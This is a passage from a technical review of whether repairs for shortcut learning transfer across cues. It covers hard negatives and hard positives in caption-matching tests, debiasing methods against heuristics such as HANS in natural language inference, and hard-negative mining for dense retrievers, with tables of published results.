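Training on replaced words, by contrast, raised accuracy on old-style swaps from 69 to 90 percent, but on fluent swaps only from 71 to 75 percent. Most of the apparent transfer between kinds of edit probably came from awkward wording that all the rule-made captions shared. A test that grouped the edits into families but used only the old captions would have made the transfer look successful.

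Even the gains on fluent captions may be overstated. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found that a captioning model given only the text scored 82.4 percent on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9 percent for CLIP. Where ChatGPT had made the wrong caption longer by adding an object or attribute, the language model LLaMA-2 was right more than 90 percent of the time by choosing the caption with the higher total probability, a measure that favors short texts. The grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used as a filter scored 52.7 percent, but two closely related models scored about 68 percent and a different language model scored 79.5 percent. Filtering had removed the artifacts that the two text-only filter models could detect but left others.

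### Captions that change but stay correct

All these tests measure whether a model rejects an edited caption that is wrong. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether it accepts an edited caption that is still right. For the caption "cutting board next to pan", the hard negative is "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive is "cutting board near pan". When the hard negative swaps attributes between two objects, the hard positive only reverses the order in which the caption names the objects. The researchers made 56,191 such examples, about half with a replaced word and half with a swap.

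A model passes the strict test if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues call it brittle on an example if the wrong caption lands between the two correct ones. These are the percentages for replaced words:

| Model | Original above wrong caption | Both correct captions above wrong one | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 |
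| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 |
| Trained by Kamath and colleagues on hard negatives | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 |
| Same, with hard positives added | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 |
| People | 97 | 97 | 0 |

DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained on altered captions and on extra descriptions written by a language model. It beat CLIP by 26 points on the usual test but by only 2 on the strict one, which was the most extreme case. Of the seven earlier models that Kamath and colleagues tested, five still beat CLIP on the strict test for replaced words and six did so for swaps. Hard negatives therefore usually helped, but far less than the original results had suggested.

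The researchers had a language model write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions and added these to training. Adding them raised strict accuracy by 2.3 points on replaced words and 0.6 points on swaps, and made the model less brittle on both. Accuracy on the usual test fell from 73.9 to 69.0 percent on replaced words, as one would expect if part of that score had come from rejecting edits of any kind. A model trained on hard positives without hard negatives scored 58.5 percent on the usual test, below the original CLIP, apparently because it had learned that edits never matter.

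The test takes its replacement words from a fixed list, which produces captions like "white horse within field". A model may have given some hard positives lower scores because of their clumsy wording, the same artifact that had spoiled the earlier tests.

### Edit detection as a shortcut

Kamath and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data, in which every edited caption is wrong. A model can therefore lower the loss by checking whether a caption roughly fits the image and whether it has been edited, without learning which edits change the meaning. The hard negatives themselves made signs of editing a predictive cue.

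Their average scores for replaced words allow a rough check. The original caption's score minus the hard positive's score gives the penalty for an edit that keeps the meaning. The hard positive's score minus the hard negative's score gives the additional penalty for changing the meaning.

| Model | Penalty for a harmless edit | Additional penalty for a changed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.005 | 0.003 |
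| DAC-LLM | 0.029 | −0.003 |
| Trained on hard negatives and hard positives | 0.001 | 0.011 |

On average, DAC-LLM penalized captions only for being edited. When the training data included hard positives, the pattern reversed, because an edit no longer meant that a caption was wrong.

Ordinary paraphrases don't have this effect. An earlier team trained a model called SVLC on altered captions, and a second version on both altered captions and paraphrases of the correct ones. On the strict test, the second version did about the same on replaced words (45.0 percent against 44.5) and much worse on swaps (45.4 against 61.6). Kamath and colleagues point out that such paraphrases usually differ from the original in their whole structure. Training on them therefore doesn't stop the model from associating small edits with wrong answers. To do that, a hard positive has to show the same signs of editing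 as the negatives.

The paper also concludes that oversensitivity spreads from one kind of edit to another, but that the benefit of adding hard positives does not. The first claim rests on small differences. Models trained on replaced words were brittle on 23.2 percent of swaps on average, against 21.7 percent for CLIP, but models trained on swaps were *less* brittle than CLIP on replaced words. The second claim has better support. A model whose hard negatives and hard positives all involved replaced words was brittle on 26.5 percent of swaps, compared with 21.2 percent for one trained on swaps.

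Reward model repairs can have the same flaw. Bharadwaj and colleagues built training pairs to counter a preference for length, but a language model had rewritten only the rejected answers. A reward model could lower its loss on those pairs by detecting the rewriter's style, and it would then seem to have stopped favoring length. Including good answers that the same language model had lengthened would prevent this.

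### Tests from 2025 and 2026

SugarCrepe++, a newer version of SugarCrepe, gives each image a second correct caption in different words, and the model must score both above the wrong one. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025) compared earlier methods on both versions in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*. On examples with replaced words, DAC-LLM beat CLIP by 9 points on SugarCrepe but trailed it by 16 on SugarCrepe++. NegCLIP did better than CLIP on both, so training on altered captions doesn't always cause this drop.

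Peleg and colleagues' method, CLIC, places two photographs side by side and gives the model four correct captions and one wrong one. The wrong caption swaps a word between the two descriptions. One correct caption has the same two sentences in reverse order, which makes it a hard positive. The best version raised SugarCrepe++ accuracy from 69.5 to 76.0 percent on replaced words and from 45.7 to 61.5 percent on swaps. It also improved accuracy on the original SugarCrepe.

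The most demanding retest changes the image as well as the caption. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) made 1,776 pairs of images that differ in only one detail, such as the color of a tin. A model passes if it scores both correct pairings of image and caption above both incorrect ones. Guessing succeeds 16.7 percent of the time, but a model that favors the same caption for both images always fails, so text-only shortcuts don't help.

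All 22 models with separate image and text encoders scored below chance, and the best reached 13.9 percent. CLIP scored 4.4 percent, NegCLIP 7.0, and CLoVe, another model trained on altered captions, 5.5. Of the 14 models whose results Delisle and Perona compare, CLoVe scored highest on SugarCrepe and lowest on SugarCrepe++. They conclude that text-only negatives do not transfer to altered images, but they compare NegCLIP with a stronger CLIP model that scored 7.8 percent. NegCLIP scored 2.6 points higher than the CLIP model it started from, though some of that gain may come from the extra training on COCO.

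Most of these encoders can detect a color but not match it to the right object. They passed 17 to 52 percent of the items where one object changed color, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8 percent of the items where two objects swapped colors. The exception was DreamLIP, which passed 18.6 percent and was trained on several detailed, correct descriptions of each image.

Delisle and Perona also tested three generative models, which can examine the image and the text together, on 200 of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5 percent, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 13.0 and 12.0 percent. The Gemini model had its own shortcut, which was to favor the first image. When it had to choose the image that matched a caption, it was right 76.5 percent of the time if the correct image came first and 30.0 percent if it came second.

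## Does training against one heuristic in language inference help with others?

The caption experiments mostly varied how the wrong caption was made. Natural language inference allows a more direct test of transfer between cues because researchers have built separate test sets for word overlap, negation words, sentence length and other cues. Some have tested a single fix on several of these sets.

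In language inference, a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. The two standard training sets, SNLI and MNLI, contain about 570,000 and 433,000 pairs. Crowdworkers read each premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label, and their habits left cues to the label. For example, they often negated the premise to produce a contradiction. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 61.8 percent of SNLI test pairs correctly, compared with 34.2 percent for always giving the most common label.

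### The HANS test set

Word overlap is the most studied cue. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set built around three heuristics that a model could use without understanding the sentences.

| Heuristic | The model accepts any hypothesis that is | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
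| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The three heuristics are nested, since a complete clause in the premise is also an unbroken run of words, and any such run consists of words from the premise. It is therefore natural to treat them as one family and to count improvement that spreads from one to another as near transfer. Far transfer would be improvement on a cue outside the family, such as negation or sentence length.

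HANS has 30 sentence templates, ten for each heuristic, with 1,000 examples per template. The premise implies the hypothesis in half of the examples, so random guessing would score 50 percent. McCoy and colleagues took BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and trained it further on MNLI. It then scored 84 percent on ordinary test pairs. On HANS, it was right at least 95 percent of the time when the premise implied the hypothesis. When the premise did not imply the hypothesis, it was right 16 percent of the time on lexical overlap, 4 percent on subsequences and 16 percent on constituents. Crowdworkers scored 76 percent overall and did about equally well on both halves.

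The training data explains much of this. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could fit these negation pairs by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the overlap heuristic.

### Adding counterexamples

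The simplest fix is to generate pairs on which the heuristic fails, add them to the training data and train as usual. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples built from all 30 HANS templates, BERT scored 100 percent on HANS. Because BERT could have memorized the templates, they ran five more experiments, each leaving six templates out of training and testing on those six.

Over the 15 templates without entailment, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12 percent before the repair to 56 percent after it when the template was withheld. Over the 15 with entailment, it fell from 98 to 73 percent. Some of the apparent transfer was therefore just BERT answering "no" more often. The table separates this effect from transfer for sentence types where the researchers withheld both versions at once (percent correct, before and after).

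| Withheld sentence type | No entailment, before | After | Entailment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening adverb ("probably", "certainly") | 8 | 84 | 100 | 96 |
| Phrase attached to the subject or object, lexical overlap | 25 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Clause after "unless", "because" and similar words | 50 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Clause after a verb ("said", "remembered") | 22 | 98 | 99 | 43 |
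| Main clause next to an "unless" or "although" clause | 0 | 17 | 100 | 97 |

The first two rows show real near transfer. In the third, BERT rejected almost everything, so its perfect score on the pairs without entailment is weak evidence of transfer. When the only passive sentences in the training data were ones with entailment, BERT accepted all the passives without it, and when the only ones were without entailment, BERT rejected all the passives with it. The passive form had become a cue, much as signs of editing did in the caption experiments.

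McCoy and colleagues also tested another team's word-overlap examples, which use comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog") and differ from HANS in vocabulary and grammar. Training on all the HANS templates raised accuracy on the pairs without entailment from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short. This is again near transfer, since the new examples test the same cue.

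A much smaller repair also had some effect. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They labeled the swapped sentence as not following from the original and added 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones. These are BERT's results on HANS, in percent correct:

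| HANS examples | No entailment, before | After | Entailment, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 | – | – |
| Other lexical overlap | 30 | 66 | 96 | 77 |
| Subsequence | 5 | 23 | 99 | 85 |
| Constituent | 13 | 18 | 99 | 97 |

The improvement carried over to other sentences in the lexical overlap group, including ones with relative clauses, where accuracy on pairs without entailment rose from 33 to 83 percent. It carried over much less to the stricter heuristics, even though they belong to the same family. Averaged over the two halves of the test, accuracy rose by 8.5 points on other lexical overlap sentences, 2 points on subsequences and 1.5 points on constituents.

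Min and colleagues asked whether BERT lacked the grammatical knowledge or failed to use it. If it had the knowledge, a few examples of one construction should be enough to help with others. Training on 405 swapped pairs worked about as well as training on 1,215, which suggests that BERT already represented subjects and objects and only had to learn that they matter. Passives were an exception, improving only from 1 to 13 percent, perhaps because BERT represented them poorly. This fits the theoretical prediction that fixing a model's use of one cue helps with others to the extent that the model represents them in overlapping ways.

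Sometimes training a model to fix one kind of error does not even help it with new examples of the same kind. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, trained BERT on two types of inference that it had failed to learn from MNLI. One was the dative alternation, as in "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other was number comparison, as in "more than 7 years" and "more than 2 years".

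Training on the dative examples transferred well to new verbs, but training on simple sentences transferred less well to complex ones. Transfer was worse for the number examples. BERT learned to compare numbers from 30 to 49, yet its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70 percent even after 20,000 training examples. Rozen and colleagues suspect it had mostly memorized pairs of numbers. An ordinary test, with the same numbers as in training, would have made the training look successful. Neither experiment tested far transfer.

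### Small edits by people

Template examples cover only the faults their designer had in mind. A more open-ended alternative is counterfactually augmented data, which people create by making the smallest edit to an example that changes its label. Kaushik and colleagues built such a set from SNLI, partly to make the hypothesis alone less predictive of the label. For each pair, annotators edited the premise and the hypothesis separately to fit each of the two other labels, producing four edited versions. According to *PairCFR* (2024), which proposes a method for training on such data, the full set has 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

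Writing the edits takes annotators' time, so a fair comparison uses the same number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made that comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, using RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining. They trained it on 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 originals. On MNLI, which covers more kinds of text than SNLI, training with the edited pairs worked better than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

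Training on the edited examples gave worse results on a negation test than training on either of the other two sets. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right label unchanged. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation words and contradiction. Negation is one of the cues that make the hypothesis predictive by itself, so the edits failed to help even with the kind of cue they were supposed to address. None of the three training sets helped with word overlap, which HANS tests. Accuracy on HANS was consistently below 3 percent, so the researchers left it out of their detailed results. The low accuracy may be partly due to the small size of the training sets.

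One reason may be that the edited data was less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. Another is that an edit also affects what the model learns about the parts that stay the same. If annotators always change the label by replacing a noun, every verb appears equally often with each label, so training encourages the model to ignore verbs, even though verbs matter in other sentences. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) finds that editing only some of the meaningful features can make a model perform worse than one trained without augmentation.

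### Training with a bias-only model

The second family of repairs adds no examples. It changes how much the model learns from the ones already there.

1. Train a weak model that can use only the cue. It might see only the hypothesis, or only measures of word overlap.
2. Freeze this bias-only model and record the probability $b_k$ that it gives to each label $k$ on every training example.
3. Train the main model so that it learns less from examples that the bias-only model gets right.
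4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The methods differ in the third step. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by $1-b_y$, where $y$ is the correct label. A product of experts combines the main model's probabilities $p_k$ with those of the bias-only model and trains on the result:

$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \ell = -\log \hat p_y$$

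Residual fitting, the method of He and colleagues, adds the two models' raw scores before turning them into probabilities. With the usual classification loss, this gives the same formula.

For example, suppose every word of a hypothesis appears in the premise, and the bias-only model gives 90 percent to entailment and 5 percent to each other label. The main model gives one third to each label. If entailment is correct, the combined probability is 0.90 and the loss is 0.11. The training step raises the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to $1-\hat p_y$, which is 0.10 here and would be 0.67 in ordinary training. If neutral is correct, the loss is 3.00 and the factor is 0.95. The increase is therefore about ten times as large when the cue points to the wrong label. Reweighting produces the same ratio, with weights of 0.10 and 0.95.

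The bias-only model in effect picks out the hard examples already in the data. If the cue predicts the label on every training example, there are no hard examples, and the main model learns nothing.

The input to the bias-only model determines which shortcuts the training can correct. In one experiment by He and colleagues, a word at the start of each hypothesis indicated the correct label in up to 90 percent of training examples but was random at test time. Ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy. Models trained with a bias-only model whose input was only the hypothesis lost at most about 5 points, even though the researchers had not specified which word was the cue. Because the training data contained the cue, the experiment did not test generalization to an unseen one.

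When a cue gives the right answer for most of the training data, training a model not to rely on it can lower accuracy on examples where the cue works. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained BERT to recognize duplicate questions, a task on which word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80 percent of the training pairs. On test pairs with high overlap, a debiasing method called product of experts raised accuracy on non-duplicates from 9.8 to 49.9 percent but lowered it on duplicates from 96.9 to 71.0 percent.

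Utama and colleagues' own method lowers the main model's confidence on examples that can be solved using the cue, instead of reducing what the model learns from them. It raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1 to 69.1 percent, about the same as a product of experts (69.2 percent), with no loss on MNLI. They tested each repair only against the cue it targeted, so their results do not show whether a repair for one cue helps with others.

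### A hypothesis-only repair that helped with word overlap

He et al. tested three bias-only models on HANS. The first used only the hypothesis. The second used word overlap, negation words and the difference in length. The third used the words of both sentences but not their order. The table compares repairs based on the first two, using the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 100) for pairs without entailment. ESIM and DA are older models without BERT's pretraining.

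| Main model | Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| BERT | Hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| BERT | Word overlap | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| ESIM | None | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM | Hypothesis only | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| ESIM | Word overlap | 19.6 | 39.4 | 48.3 |
| DA | None | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| DA | Hypothesis only | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
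| DA | Word overlap | 27.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 |

The repair aimed at word overlap worked better than the hypothesis-only repair in eight of the nine comparisons, often by a wide margin. The exception was BERT on lexical overlap. A model that never sees the premise cannot measure overlap with it, so this result looks like a large amount of far transfer.

The main reason for caution is that a later team that tried a similar repair on BERT found almost no transfer. The published table gives only one score per setting, and results on HANS can vary a lot between training runs. The repaired BERT also trained for twice as many passes through the data as the ordinary one.

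The overlap repair also did poorly on a different test of word overlap, the cue it targets. That test adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers word overlap without changing the label. BERT's F1 score on entailment fell from 19.2 without the repair to 15.0 with it. On the negation version of the test, the score rose only from 2.4 to 4.3, even though the bias-only model could see negation words. According to the researchers, the odd phrases may also confuse the model in other ways, so these results may understate how well the repair works.

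### One repair, several tests

In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, the later team, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), built bias-only models for word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length. They used each one to debias a model, then tested that model on sets designed for the other cues. Each cell gives BERT's median accuracy over three runs, with reweighting first and a product of experts second.

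| Test set | No repair | Against word overlap | Against hypothesis-only cues | Against sentence length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 69.2 / 71.0 | 65.7 / 63.8 | 56.9 / 59.5 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, SNLI | 72.2 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 72.6 / 72.3 |
| Hypothesis-only cues, MNLI | 73.9 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 75.2 / 73.3 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 82.6 / 82.7 |
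| Antonyms | 85.6 | 87.0 / 87.8 | 86.0 / 85.0 | 85.7 / 85.5 |

The repair for the overlap heuristic raised accuracy on HANS by 5 to 7 points. It also helped slightly on a similar task, adding 1 to 2 points on the antonym test, where the two sentences often differ by only a few words.

There is little sign of far transfer. The first four rows contain 16 results for repairs tested on a different cue. Ten were losses, and the largest gain was 1.9 points. The overlap repair made BERT 3 to 4 points worse on hypothesis-only cues in MNLI, and the length repair made it 4 to 7 points worse on HANS. The hypothesis-only repair, which had seemed to transfer well in the earlier experiment, left HANS accuracy unchanged or raised it by 1.9 points. Many of the smaller differences could be chance, but a strong general effect should have been visible.

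Repairing a model for all three cues at once did not solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the three reweighting factors, HANS accuracy fell to 54.6 percent, well below the unrepaired model. Combining the three bias-only models in one product gave 61.5 percent. Training three separately repaired models and combining their predictions worked better, with 72.5 percent on HANS and no loss on the other four tests in the table. However, the baseline was a single model, and combining several models usually helps even without a repair, so some of the gain may not come from the repairs.

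### The other end of the overlap scale

A model that accepts hypotheses because they share many words with the premise may also reject them because they share few. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested this by sorting SNLI pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. When all the words did, BERT was right on 99.7 percent of entailment pairs and 13.3 percent of non-entailment pairs. When at least one word but fewer than a fifth of them did, it was right on 55.5 percent of entailment pairs and 96.7 percent of non-entailment pairs.

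They then tried three general debiasing methods, including a product of experts that used a small language model as its bias-only model. This method raised BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs without entailment from 29.3 to 62.2 percent, but lowered it on pairs with entailment from 98.5 to 71.6 percent. At low word overlap, all three debiased models performed about the same as the original, so the gain at high overlap did not extend across the full range of this single cue.

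Some of the errors at low overlap may not come from a shortcut. Recognizing that people playing poker are playing "a card game" requires knowing what the words mean, and some SNLI labels are wrong. Still, a bias toward answering "no" would explain BERT's very high accuracy on low-overlap pairs without entailment.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging about transfer. One of the three repairs further trains a model on about 66,000 examples that were hard for a simpler model to learn. It raised BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs without entailment from 29.3 to 55.9 percent. Rajaee and colleagues then removed the 6,350 examples that most resembled HANS, those with at least 80 percent overlap and no entailment, from this further training. BERT still reached 51.1 percent, keeping about four fifths of its gain, and RoBERTa kept about three fifths of its own.

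Hard examples of other kinds evidently helped with word overlap. But both models had already seen the removed examples in their first round of training, so the experiment does not show that they could have learned to handle word overlap without seeing any such examples.

The same study suggests that the shortcut comes from training on the task rather than from pretraining. Without any inference training, BERT scored 57.5 percent on HANS pairs with entailment and 53.1 percent on pairs without it. After a few dozen training examples, it scored about 98 and 3 percent, respectively. Balancing the examples for word overlap reduced the gap somewhat, but the results varied widely between runs.

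### Larger models and more varied data

These experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Most used the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which have little more than 100 million parameters, far fewer than the language models developers now build reward models from. The amount of transfer may differ in larger models.

Among models of that generation, a better base model helped more than a targeted repair. Liu and colleagues tested several models trained only on MNLI, with no repair. HANS accuracy was 63.8 percent for BERT-base, 70.4 for BERT-large, 72.0 for RoBERTa-base and 80.0 for RoBERTa-large. The improvement extended beyond word overlap, with RoBERTa-large averaging 81.5 percent over all the challenge tests, compared with 72.4 percent for BERT-base.

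More varied training data also helped with several cues at once. Training basic RoBERTa on MNLI and three other inference datasets together raised its HANS accuracy from 72.0 to 77.0 percent and its average over the challenge tests from 77.8 to 80.7. One of the added datasets consists of examples people wrote to fool existing models. The combined data was also much larger, so we can't attribute the gain to those examples alone.

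## Do hard negatives make dense retrievers better outside their training data?

The repairs in language inference started from a cue that researchers had already identified. Developers of dense retrievers usually don't identify a cue first. They use a search system to find wrong passages that rank highly, then train the retriever to score those passages lower, so these hard negatives counter whatever cues misled the search system. If this training made retrievers rely less on surface cues in general, they should also do better on collections outside their training data.

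Researchers often test this with BEIR, a benchmark of search tasks from medicine, finance, fact checking and other fields. A BEIR score measures transfer between cues only indirectly. A new collection differs from the training data in topic, style and how well each cue predicts relevance, so a low score can have several causes.

### How developers mine negatives

In-batch negatives need no mining, so they take the least compute to obtain. Each question in a training batch comes with a relevant passage, and the other questions' passages serve as its negatives. Almost all of these are about something else, so the retriever already scores them low and learns little from them. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that a random batch from a collection of millions seldom contains a harder negative.

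Keyword search finds harder negatives. BM25, the standard formula, scores a passage by the question words it contains, gives rare words more weight and adjusts for passage length. Developers run the search once before training, remove the passages known to be relevant and use the remaining top results as negatives.

ANCE, the method of Xiong and colleagues, uses the retriever being trained to choose its negatives. While some processors train the model, others encode the whole collection with a recent copy of it. For each relevant passage, ANCE picks one negative at random from the 200 passages this copy ranks highest. It switches to a newer copy every 10,000 batches, so the negatives reflect the retriever's recent mistakes.

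Xiong and colleagues compared these sources on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions that they also used for training. In the table, MRR@10 is the average score across questions, where each question scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten.

| Negatives | MRR@10 | Relevant passages found in the top 1,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, in batch | 0.261 | 94.9 |
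| BM25 | 0.299 | 92.8 |
| BM25 and random | 0.311 | 95.2 |
| ANCE, after a start on BM25 negatives | 0.330 | 95.9 |

BM25 negatives alone improved the top of the ranking but made the retriever miss more of the relevant passages. That improvement is uncertain, because *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (2021) reports that BM25 negatives did worse than random ones on almost every measure.

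Any mining method can pick up false negatives, which are relevant passages that the training data marks as wrong. Annotators judge only a few passages per question, so a highly ranked passage without a label may be one that nobody read. *RocketQA* (2020) introduced a filter that scores each mined passage with a cross-encoder, a slower model that processes the question and passage together, and discards those that score as relevant. According to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), RocketQA's accuracy drops quickly without the filter.

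Recent work still combines these steps. *WebFAQ 2.0* (Dinzinger, Topi and colleagues, 2026), which collected questions and answers from websites, took the top 200 BM25 results for each question and scored them with a cross-encoder. In one version, it dropped candidates scoring above 0.9 as probably correct and those below 0.1 as too easy, then sampled four of the rest.

*CA-HNM* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) checks candidates with explicit rules instead. A lesson on advanced SQL optimization counts as a negative for "beginner SQL joins" because both its topic and its level are wrong. Negatives chosen this way gave a higher average score than unchecked negatives of similar rank in six of eight set-ups, and the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in four. Each retriever was tested on the collection it had trained on, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to new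 domains.

### What one BM25 negative teaches

Take the question "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" and three invented passages of 13 words each:

- Relevant: "The Sydney Opera House is the work of Jørn Utzon, a Danish architect."
- Random negative: "Green leaves use sunlight to turn water and carbon dioxide into stored sugar."
- BM25 negative: "The Sydney Opera House has a shop that sells scarves designed by students."

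Suppose the retriever's score has one weight per property, like the reward model's score in the padding and flattery example. The last two columns show the relevant passage's value minus the negative's, and this difference determines how each weight changes.

| Property | Relevant | Random negative | BM25 negative | Change from random negative | Change from BM25 negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
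| Answers the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Matches among "designed", "Sydney", "Opera", "House" | 3 | 0 | 4 | +3 | −1 |
| Opens with the topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| Length in words | 13 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Training against the random negative teaches the retriever to favor passages that match the question's words and passages that open with the topic. The BM25 negative matches more of the question's words than the right answer does, so training against it lowers the weight on word matches. It doesn't change the preference for passages that open with the topic, because the BM25 negative and the right answer open with the same four words.

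Real BM25 negatives are also skewed on some other cues. For example, when two passages match the query equally well, BM25 ranks the shorter one higher, so its negatives may slightly discourage a preference for short text. But they rarely isolate negation. BM25 gives little weight to a word as common as "not", so a passage that denies what the question asks about appears among the negatives only by chance.

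*Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (Yuksel, Rau and Kamps, 2025) likewise describes BM25 negatives as biased toward exact word matches. Xiong and colleagues, however, warn that these negatives may lead a retriever to do little more than imitate keyword search. That sounds like the opposite of a penalty on word matches, though both effects are possible. A retriever trained only on BM25 negatives practices sorting passages that keyword search has already found, but gets little practice at rejecting passages that look relevant for other reasons. This would fit its lower share of relevant passages in the top 1,000.

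### Gains on the training domain, losses elsewhere

In *Back to Basics*, Lee, Soldaini and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-based retrievers with and without hard negatives from MS MARCO, then tested them on MS MARCO and 13 other BEIR datasets. One design had separate encoders for questions and passages, and the other had a shared encoder. They trained each either by updating all its parameters or with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains added ones, about 0.25 percent as many. Scores are nDCG@10, which has a maximum of 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

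| Encoders | Parameters trained | MS MARCO, without | With hard negatives | Other datasets, without | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | All | 31.1 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 33.8 |
| Separate | LoRA | 30.2 | 30.9 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| Shared | All | 31.3 | 36.9 | 37.3 | 31.1 |
| Shared | LoRA | 29.4 | 34.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |

Hard negatives raised scores on the training domain and lowered them elsewhere in all four comparisons. When all parameters were trained, scores fell on 12 of the 13 other datasets with either design. The exception was Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, where scores rose by 1.2 points with one design and 1.7 with the other. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa showed the same pattern, with losses of 1.1 to 2.6 points outside the training domain.

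Adding more random negatives, by contrast, improved results both on MS MARCO and elsewhere. With LoRA and separate encoders, making the batch four times as large raised the MS MARCO score from 30.2 to 31.8 and the average elsewhere from 39.0 to 40.2.

Lee and colleagues then trained on Natural Questions with hard negatives from either BM25 or DPR. DPR, the dense retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, is much better than BM25 at finding answers to these questions.

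| Hard negatives | Natural Questions, all parameters | Other datasets, all parameters | Natural Questions, LoRA | Other datasets, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 29.3 | 38.2 | 31.6 |
| BM25 | 51.7 | 23.2 | 43.5 | 24.8 |
| DPR | 52.0 | 28.2 | 47.8 | 33.2 |
| BM25 and DPR | 52.7 | 26.4 | 51.3 | 30.2 |

Only the combination of LoRA training and negatives from the better retriever improved results on both the training dataset and other datasets, where the average rose from 31.6 to 33.2. Larger models also improved on other datasets, by 1.4 points for BERT-large and 1.0 for RoBERTa-large. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the same negatives slightly lowered the average at every model size.

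Training with BM25 negatives lowered scores by 6 to 7 points, with especially large losses on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. With LoRA, the Quora score was 37.4 without hard negatives, 37.8 with DPR negatives and 18.5 with BM25 negatives. Duplicate questions often share words, and keyword search scores 80.8 on this dataset in the results of Yuksel and colleagues. A retriever that had learned to discount word matches would do badly there, so the drop may be due to overcorrection. Lee and colleagues suggest instead that BM25 produces more false negatives. They did not test either explanation.

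Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a similar trade-off in a system that retrieves short answer phrases instead of passages (*Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval*). They trained it on Natural Questions, collected the wrong phrases it ranked highest and trained it further with these as negatives. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the top result was correct.

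| Test | Without hard negatives | With hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, phrase | 43.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, phrase | 51.3 | 47.0 |
| Natural Questions, passage | 57.1 | 58.6 |
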